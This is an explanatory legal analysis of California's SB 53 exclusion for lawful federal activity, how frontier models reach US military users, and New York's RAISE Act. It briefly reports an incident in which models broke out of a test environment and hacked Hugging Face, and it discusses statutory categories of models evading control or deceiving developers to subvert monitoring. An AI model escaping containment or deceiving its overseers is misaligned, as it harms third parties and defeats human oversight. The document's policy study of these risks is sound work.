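# The exclusion of lawful federal activity in California's SB 53 and military uses of frontier AI models

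## What SB 53 requires, and how AI models reach military customers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the companies that build the largest AI models to assess the risk that those models will contribute to a catastrophe, and to publish how they manage that risk. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", although the government, through its military and intelligence agencies, has more reason than any other customer to use these models for lethal purposes. The exclusion raises the questions of how much risk goes unassessed and how much choice the Constitution left California.

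Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, described SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The state Senate agreed to the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The legislature's findings, which open the statute, say that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The act therefore makes the practice compulsory.

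### Which developers the act covers

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations in total (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial archive copy of the full text). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), so the revenue of the whole corporate group counts toward the threshold.

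By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these coverage definitions. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

Most of the act hangs on this one term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

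- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The scale of the harm is therefore not enough to meet the definition. If a model gave bad advice to a person who stayed in charge and a thousand people died as a result, the event would qualify only if the advice concerned one of the listed weapons or the model had evaded its controls.

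### The duties

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document describes how the company sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, what mitigations it applies, when it brings in outside assessors, and how it guards against theft of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The act sets no thresholds itself and does not prohibit the release of any model, but a large developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

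Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and generally applicable restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers often release alongside a model, meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

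Some of the risk arises inside the company, where staff may use a model heavily before anyone else has it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the office. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

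Incident reports go to the same office. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
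- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. Developers may then comply with the federal rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to send reports to California.

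SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. If the act required a company to assess a classified use, the company could therefore publish the fact that it had done so and redact the rest.

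The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that the act has been violated, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, a developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors too, but amendments removed that protection.

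Those amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers are liable. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but face no civil penalty for violating them. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a liable company's annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue.

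The act leaves other state law in place, and that law may constrain developers more than the act does. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), reported that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

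Under its closing provisions, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, or to the extent that federal law preempts it. Preemption means that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The act does not mention intergovernmental immunity, the constitutional rule that a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or those who deal with it.

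### How a model reaches a military user

A developer can sell a model directly to the government, a prime contractor can build the model into its own platform, or a cloud company can host it on a classified network. The same model often reaches military customers by more than one of these routes.

The clearest example of direct supply is GenAI.mil, a portal that the Defense Department (rebranded the Department of War by executive order in 2025) launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The department describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for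 document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Any use of these models that came near the statutory definition of catastrophic risk would more likely be on classified systems.

The best-documented route there is through Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir operates the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence and other data. Anthropic's Claude reached classified users largely as a component of Maven, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

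Outsiders can't easily tell even which model runs inside such a platform. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him on how Maven's users liked ChatGPT and Grok instead. Yet people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, about a week before its statement of 5 October (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline).

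Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle provide the secure computing environments in which models run, so the department can add a model to a cloud it already uses without building new infrastructure.

Under SB 53, the duties generally stay with the developer, whichever route a model takes to a military customer. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Federal agencies and Palantir are both third parties. A company that only hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer. On the most natural reading, a contractor that fine-tunes someone else's model is not one either, unless the contractor's own computing exceeds 10^26 operations.

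As a result, the developer that must do the assessment may know little about how the military uses its model, while the prime contractor, which may know the most, may have no obligations under SB 53. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that hundreds of Google employees raised a similar concern in April 2026. They urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

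Military customers can also lack information about the models they buy. In October 2026 the Defense Department issued contract templates to enforce a federal policy on ideological neutrality in AI. In one of them, the department acknowledges that what a contractor can disclose will depend on its place in the supply chain and its relationship with the model's developer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

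### The agreements, and who supplies the Defense Department now

In July 2025 the Defense Department chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million.

The larger round of agreements came on 1 May 2026, with no published prices. The War Department announced seven companies in the morning and added Oracle the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). In its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department said the eight would deploy their technology on its classified networks (Impact Levels 6 and 7) for "lawful operational use". Noury (2026) asked about the financial terms for *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* and got no immediate response.

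An agreement is also not necessarily a contract. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the companies had active contracts and that others would sign formal ones later. OpenAI said its entry on the list referred to a deal from earlier in the year. Some of what the public knows about such arrangements comes from litigation. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

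The word "lawful" recurs in these agreements and also appears in SB 53's exclusion. Google's classified deal, signed days before the May announcement, permits "any lawful government purpose", according to a report in The Information cited in Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. OpenAI says its own contracts are more restrictive and prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

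The companies with current agreements are these:

| Company | What it supplies | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | GenAI.mil; agreement for classified networks | Vincent, War Department |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | GenAI.mil; Maven; agreement for classified networks | Vincent, War Department |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Grok | GenAI.mil; Maven; agreement for classified networks | Vincent, War Department |
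| Nvidia | Nemotron, a family of open models | Agreement for classified networks | Los Angeles Times |
| Reflection | Open models; none released when it signed | Agreement for classified networks | TechSpot |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Secure cloud environments | Agreements for classified networks | TechSpot |

Some companies on the list may not be frontier developers. Reflection had no public model when it signed, so it is unclear whether it had passed the computing threshold. Nvidia's open models raise a separate difficulty because customers can inspect and modify them, and can adapt them for defence use without Nvidia's involvement.

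Anthropic no longer supplies the department. A spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk in October 2026 that all use had ended, after a dispute over the limits the company wanted in its contract (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the designation excluding the company still stood on 20 November. Civilian agencies remain customers. Under an agreement of 27 October, they can buy Claude at a 40 per cent discount from Anthropic, from resellers and, in time, through the major cloud platforms, according to BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). SB 53's exclusion also applies to these sales, because it covers the lawful activity of the whole federal government, not only its armed forces.

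## The exclusion of lawful federal activity in SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk ends by excluding three sources of risk, one of which is "lawful activity of the federal government". The other two are information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The full text, which AGORA archives, does not define "lawful", "activity" or "federal government".

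### How the clause entered the bill

The exclusion was a late addition to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, gives the definition of catastrophic risk at that time and lists no exclusions. None of the committee amendments it summarises concerned the federal government.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it heavily on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held another hearing six days later, and its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), listed the federal exclusion among the changes. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and LegiScan lists the Senate's final vote on the following day. Legislators had about a week with the new text, and the committee warned that some advocates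 might not have had time to update their positions.

None of the three legislative analyses from that week gives a specific reason for the exclusion or names anyone who asked for it. The committee put it under "various exemptions" in a long list of changes and gave one general explanation for all of them, that they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly floor vote, repeats the list without that explanation. The Senate's analysis describes the September amendments without mentioning the exclusion.

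The arguments that the committee quoted don't show whether opponents asked for the exclusion. In a joint letter about the September version, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised the national security concern that foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. They also argued that it would be better not to require sensitive disclosures than to make developers justify redactions. Both points concern secrecy, and neither is a request to leave federal uses out of the assessment. Anthropic's letter of support doesn't mention the exclusion either.

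In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. The most likely motive for the exclusion is caution about the Constitution, but this is an inference from the wording, and the analyses do not record it.

The legislators may also have seen little connection between their bill and the military. The committee based its outline of AI risks on the *International AI Safety Report*, and noted in a footnote that the report does not address lethal autonomous weapons, which it described as typically narrow systems built for that purpose. General-purpose models now run inside military platforms such as Maven, so the distinction between general-purpose AI and military systems is less clear than the footnote implies.

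SB 1047 had no exclusion for lawful federal activity. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed three exceptions to its definition of "critical harm." Wiener kept close versions of two of them in SB 53, for publicly accessible information and for harm involving other software. The third excluded harm that did not come from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model, and the main definition in SB 53 covers this point in similar words. SB 1047 dealt with the federal government only through clauses on conflicting contracts and preemption, and SB 53 has both.

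The September amendments also narrowed the main definition. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and one that could commit certain serious crimes with "limited human intervention". The final text covers cyberattacks and crimes only if no human exercises meaningful oversight. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a cyberattack or murder that a human directs the model to commit is outside the definition at any scale. Many military uses would therefore not require assessment even if the legislature repealed the exclusion.

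### What happens to each duty

The exclusion is part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so it weakens only the duties that use that term. It does not exempt federal customers, or the models they buy, from the law.

| Duty | Depends on catastrophic risk? | What remains if the risk comes from lawful federal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Mostly | Security of unreleased weights, internal governance, response to incidents |
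| Risk summaries in the transparency report | Yes | Nothing |
| Basic transparency report | No | The whole duty |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Yes | Nothing, but the exclusion will seldom apply |
| Incident report: weights stolen or altered, causing death or injury | No | The whole duty |
| Incident report: harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Nothing |
| Incident report: loss of control causing death or injury | No | The whole duty |
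| Incident report: model deceives its developer | Yes | Reports of deception that also increases other catastrophic risks |
| Ban on false statements | Partly | Statements about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly | Reports that the developer has violated the act |

The exclusion removes less from the framework and the risk summaries when a model is also sold to the public. The developer must still test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because an ordinary customer might try, and the result is informative whoever the user is. The developer may leave out the part of the risk that depends on federal use, such as how reliably the model performs in a military system, how closely officers supervise it, or what changes when an agency receives it with fewer safeguards. A developer that supplied a model only to federal agencies would have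 no ordinary customers whose use it had to assess, though the risk that someone might steal the model would still count.

A developer may choose to assess federal uses anyway, but it is unclear whether a promise to do so would bind it. The act requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but it defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which excludes lawful federal activity. If a company promised in its framework to assess military uses and then did not, the Attorney General could sue based on the published document. The company could reply that the promise fell outside the statute's definition of a framework.

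The basic transparency report requirement applies in full when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model to a federal agency. The developer must publish the model's intended uses even if the agency is the only customer, subject to the secrecy provisions below. It does not have to publish limits that appear in one customer's contract, because the duty covers only "generally applicable" restrictions.

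SB 53 does not require a developer to assess in advance the risk that its model will fail during a lawful military operation. But if loss of control of the model then injures even one person, the developer must report the incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. The threshold of 50 casualties is part of the definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply to this kind of incident. In practice, the reporting duty may seldom take effect, because the act does not define loss of control and the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen if the model runs on a classified network.

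Internal-use assessments concern the developer's own use of its models, so they rarely involve federal activity. A project in which company staff run a model on an agency's behalf could be an exception.

### Whether the exclusion covers accidents

The exclusion covers risk "from" lawful federal activity, and "from" could be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose an agency lawfully runs a model on its own network, and the model evades the agency's control and disables a power grid, killing hundreds of people.

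On the narrow reading, the developer should have assessed that risk. The agency's lawful activity was running the model, and nobody in the agency attacked the grid. The exclusion would cover only harm that the government itself does, such as deaths from an air strike. Several features of the act support this reading. It requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings list loss of control among the dangers that concerned it. The definition also expressly covers a model that evades the control of its user, and that user may well be a federal agency. The two neighbouring exclusions remove risks to which the model adds little or nothing, which suggests that the federal exclusion is for harm for which the government, not the model, is responsible.

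On the broad reading, the exclusion also covers accidents, just as the risk from mining includes the collapse of a mine, which no miner intends. The neighbouring exclusion for harm involving other software applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The drafters therefore knew how to write such a limit, and they did not write one for federal activity.

The narrow reading is more persuasive when a model escapes control, but the two readings agree on much of what could go wrong in military use. If a model misidentifies a target and the military attacks it in an honest and reasonable mistake, the attack may still be lawful. If so, the exclusion would apply on either reading, because the attack is certainly something the government did.

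The text gives little support to a third reading, that the exclusion covers every risk from a model the government uses. The exclusion describes an activity, not a model or a customer. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights from a federal network and used them in a cyberattack, the risk would come from the thief's activity, not the federal government's. The exclusion also does not mention other governments, so a developer that sells the same model to an allied military, a city police force or a National Guard unit under a governor's command cannot rely on it for those customers' activities.

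### Whether a contractor's work counts

Private companies do much of the work on military AI. The exclusion covers activity "of the federal government", and the act does not specify whether that includes Palantir operating Maven or a developer adapting a model for an agency.

The act's wording favours a strict reading of the exclusion. In the contract-conflict clause, the drafters distinguished between "a federal government entity" and the developer that contracts with it. If they had wanted the exclusion to cover contractors, they could have added activity "on behalf of" the government. The act also defines catastrophic risk in terms of the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If doing those things for an agency counted as federal activity, a developer could lose most of its duties for a model by signing a federal contract, even though the legislature wrote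 a separate and much narrower clause about contracts.

A strict reading of the exclusion can produce odd results, though. The government can only act through people, many of whom work for companies. If a soldier and a contractor carry out the same order with the same software, it makes little sense to assess the risk from one and not the other.

A test based on control would avoid both problems. Work a contractor does under the government's specific direction would count as federal activity, but decisions the company makes for itself would not. Palantir staff who ran an analysis on an officer's orders would fall within the exclusion. A developer's choices about training methods, testing and security for its weights would usually fall outside it, even if the Defense Department paid for the model. The text does not require this test, but the test follows the ordinary meaning of the words more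 closely than a rule that included all contractors or none.

### Who decides what is lawful

SB 53 doesn't specify which body of law determines whether an activity is "lawful". California law is an unlikely standard, because a state court would then judge the armed forces by the state's penal code. Federal law is more plausible, and it includes the Constitution, acts of Congress, and treaties such as the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions. Officials and their critics often disagree about what these sources permit.

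The exclusion may change little for killings. The definition covers conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a human did it, and a lawful killing in war is not murder. A lawful strike would therefore usually fall outside this part of the definition even without the exclusion, which does not apply to unlawful strikes. The exclusion has more effect on cyberattacks, which the definition covers whether or not they are crimes.

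The US military's strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific show how hard it can be to determine whether military action is lawful. The strikes began on 2 September 2025, three days before the exclusion entered the bill. The administration said the boats carried drugs and told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which in its view made the people aboard legitimate targets. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said the strikes violated international human rights law, and many specialists in the law of war consider them unlawful killings. Each boat carries far fewer than 50 people, so no single strike would meet the threshold for catastrophic risk, but a larger operation could rest on the same disputed legal theory.

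A developer whose model might be used in such an operation would have to decide whether the exclusion applied, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to settle this in advance. The developer would be badly placed to judge, because it may not see the intelligence or legal advice behind the operation and has a commercial reason to accept its customer's view. The Attorney General could disagree and sue, leaving a court to decide, perhaps years later and without access to evidence the government refused to release. Courts generally expect a party that relies on a statutory exception to prove that it applies. But this exclusion is part of a definition that the Attorney General has to satisfy, so the burden of proof is also open to argument.

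A developer that relied honestly on a mistaken legal opinion could still be in breach, because the act's good-faith exemption covers false statements, not missing assessments. Since the exclusion applies only to lawful activity, the definition still includes the risk of illegal federal use. A developer must assess that risk if it can foresee that an agency might use its model illegally, with consequences on the required scale. An operation's legality can also change when a court rules or a new administration withdraws its predecessor's advice. A cautious developer would assess the use without trying to predict its legality, which would take little extra work if the technical risk is the same either way.

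The Department of Technology's yearly review won't clarify any of this wording, because it doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Changing the exclusion would require a new bill.

### Contracts, preemption and secrecy

Three other provisions limit what SB 53 can require when the customer is a federal agency. Unlike the exclusion, they can affect duties unrelated to catastrophic risk.

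The contract-conflict clause suspends the act to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer". A strict conflict presumably means the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act. A contract that lets the Defense Department use a model for any lawful purpose creates no conflict, because the developer can supply the model and still assess it. But a contract that prohibits the developer from revealing the model's existence would conflict with the duty to publish a transparency report. Even then, the words "to the extent" would leave other duties in force, including any duty to assess the model privately.

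The clause gives the two parties considerable power because they can create the conflict themselves. It does not require the secrecy term to be necessary, or the developer to tell California about it.

Under the clause's wording, the result also depends on how the government obtains the model. A direct contract between OpenAI and the Defense Department qualifies. Palantir's contract for Maven probably does not, because Palantir is probably not a frontier developer. A subcontract between Palantir and the developer does not qualify either, because neither company is a federal entity. If the department required secrecy from Palantir and Palantir passed that requirement on to the developer, the developer could not rely on the clause. The same problem arises when an agency buys a model through a cloud company, or when the parties have announced an agreement but not yet turned it into a contract.

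SB 1047's version was narrower. Its clause suspended only the section containing the main safety duties and left the whistleblower section in force. It also stated that those duties applied to any use outside a federal contract, even if a federal agency had already used or trained the same model. SB 53's clause covers the whole act, and the act has no such statement. A developer could argue that a federal contract prohibiting any discussion of a model's capabilities also relieves it of disclosure duties for the public version. The words "to the extent" arguably limit the clause to what the contract prohibits, but SB 1047 would have settled the point explicitly.

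The preemption clause adds less, because federal law would override conflicting state law even without it. The clause confirms that California did not intend to resist that override, and a separate provision keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part or application. These two provisions would have limited the damage to the act if the legislature had omitted the exclusion and a court had found that some duty could not apply to federal work.

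The July version of the bill, which predates the exclusion, already allowed published documents to be redacted on national security grounds, so the legislature did not need the exclusion to keep military secrets out of public reports. The exclusion goes further than redaction by removing the obligation to make the assessment whose result would be redacted.

The redaction right applies only to documents that a developer publishes. Developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The act exempts these documents from public records requests and restricts access to the internal-use material to staff who need it, but it does not authorise developers to redact classified details before submission. A developer with a reportable incident on a classified network would have to rely on the contract-conflict clause, if it had a direct contract,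 or on federal secrecy law through the preemption clause.

### Whistleblowers and the Nevada example

The whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk separately, with the same federal exclusion. It covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The exclusion therefore limits which dangers to the public these employees are protected in reporting. It does not affect their protection when they report a violation of the act.

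Other employees can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI notes that this includes breaches of SB 53, such as a false statement about a framework or a failure to report an incident. The contract-conflict clause does not affect section 1102.5 because that section is not part of SB 53.

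An employee who suspects that a federal use is illegal is therefore in a fairly good position. A covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, and serious doubts about an operation's legality, such as those about the boat strikes, would help show that the exclusion did not apply. A report of illegal conduct may also qualify under section 1102.5. The exclusion hurts an employee who accepts that a use is lawful but thinks it could kill many people, perhaps because the model is too unreliable for the task.

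Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objects to the exclusion because, she argues, employees need to be able to warn about lawful federal activity that carries a catastrophic risk. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) gives the example of atomic testing in Nevada, which was lawful federal activity but killed people and damaged their health. In 1990, Congress created a compensation programme for people who had become ill after living downwind of the tests.

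Even without the exclusion, SB 53 would not cover a case like the Nevada tests, because the act counts only harm from a single incident. The government carried out about a hundred tests above ground over more than a decade, and the resulting cancers appeared over many years. LawAI criticises the single-incident requirement separately, because it leaves out a model that causes hundreds of deaths through different channels at different times.

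A stronger reply to Luskin is that federal law already protects many of the people she has in mind. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code prohibits defence contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to come from illegal activity or threaten a minimum number of deaths, and employees may report it to members of Congress, inspectors general and responsible managers in their own company. These are better recipients of military secrets than California's Attorney General, because an employee who sent classified information to a state official could commit a federal crime regardless of state law.

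That reply is incomplete, because Section 4701 does not cover reports about the activities of intelligence agencies, which come under separate rules, and it is less certain whether it applies to agreements other than ordinary contracts or grants. SB 53 also already protects reports to "a federal authority" and to the employee's own superiors. California could have protected an engineer who told her manager that a lawful deployment was dangerous, and the state would not have had to receive any secret or judge the government. The exclusion removes that protection too, even though the state would be regulating only a private company's treatment of its staff.

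## New York's RAISE Act and other laws and bills with a similar definition

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same exclusion as California's SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The version that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, had no such exclusion. The legislature added the exclusion three months later, when it replaced the whole text with one modelled on SB 53. Illinois has since enacted an equivalent exclusion, and a bill in Congress contains the same one.

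### The text signed in December 2025

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the original law to 19 December 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come about through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

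The text did not exclude federal activity. The closest provision was the definition of "deploy", which left out using or supplying a model for "complying with federal or state laws". A developer might have relied on those words if a federal statute compelled it to hand over a model, but it could not have done so if it had only won a contract.

The part about crimes would seldom have covered lawful federal conduct. The part about weapons was not limited to crimes, so a developer that supplied a model to a federal nuclear weapons laboratory would have had to consider the laboratory's own work. But harm that another person inflicted counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. The laboratory's weapons work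 would probably meet the foreseeability condition, since that work is the laboratory's purpose.

Besides requiring disclosure, the original act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the Attorney General seek an injunction. The text contained no exception for supplying a model to the Defense Department, so New York could have asked a court to stop a company from doing so. The court might well have refused on constitutional grounds.

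New York's first approach was to require the assessment and protect the secret parts of it through redaction. Developers could remove federally controlled information from their published safety protocols, and state officials could ask for a fuller copy, with redactions only where federal law required them.

### The rewrite of March 2026

Hochul's approval memorandum already described a different law, which she had negotiated with the legislature, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so the version without the exclusion appears to have been in force for about a week.

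The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the RAISE Act's original article and replaced it with a new one. Section 1420(3) of the new article follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same threshold, the same three kinds of conduct and the same three exclusions. The exclusion for lawful federal activity is in paragraph (b)(ii).

Published summaries of the New York law sometimes get these points wrong. Some add a condition to the third kind of conduct, requiring that the model evade control in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute's wording is only "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The extra words come from the definition of a critical safety incident, where they apply to a model that deceives its developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier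 AI Developers* (2026) gives the definition correctly. The firm's earlier comparison, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), combines the 100-death threshold from the signed text with penalties that came only with the amendment.

New York most likely adopted the exclusion because it came with the rest of California's definition. New York left out SB 53's contract-conflict clause and whistleblower chapter, both of which are outside the chapter of California law that it followed. A legislature mainly worried about interfering with federal operations would have had good reason to keep the contract-conflict clause. New York's adoption of the exclusion is therefore weak evidence that its lawmakers thought the Constitution required it.

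### How the two states treat federal customers

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Excludes lawful federal activity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contract-conflict clause | Yes | No | No |
| Bans deployment of unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
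| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General and homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law is stricter about secret sales because it lacks California's contract-conflict clause. Suppose an intelligence agency buys a new model on the condition that the developer never reveals that the model exists. California's clause would suspend the developer's duty to publish a basic transparency report. In New York the developer would still have to publish, and could only redact the report. If even a heavily redacted report would reveal the model's existence, the developer would have to argue that federal secrecy law overrides the state's law, and a contract term alone might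 not be enough to support that argument.

New York's rule is also more consistent because it treats a developer that sells directly to an agency the same as one that sells through Palantir.

The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". GenAI.mil is so widely available that it almost certainly operates partly in the state, but a model that a company builds in California for a single classified network might not.

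New York tightened the duty to report incidents more than any other duty. As in California, the exclusion does not affect reports of a loss of control that injures someone. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. If a company engineer hears that a model on a military network did not follow its operators' instructions and injured someone, the company may have to report before it has finished investigating.

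The report includes only the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. As in California, developers have no right to redact classified details from the report. New York exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office may consider national security before sharing them with other agencies. Neither protection makes it lawful to send the office classified information.

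The office may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but only if developers send it copies of their federal reports at the same time. That requirement would make the option hard to use for classified incidents.

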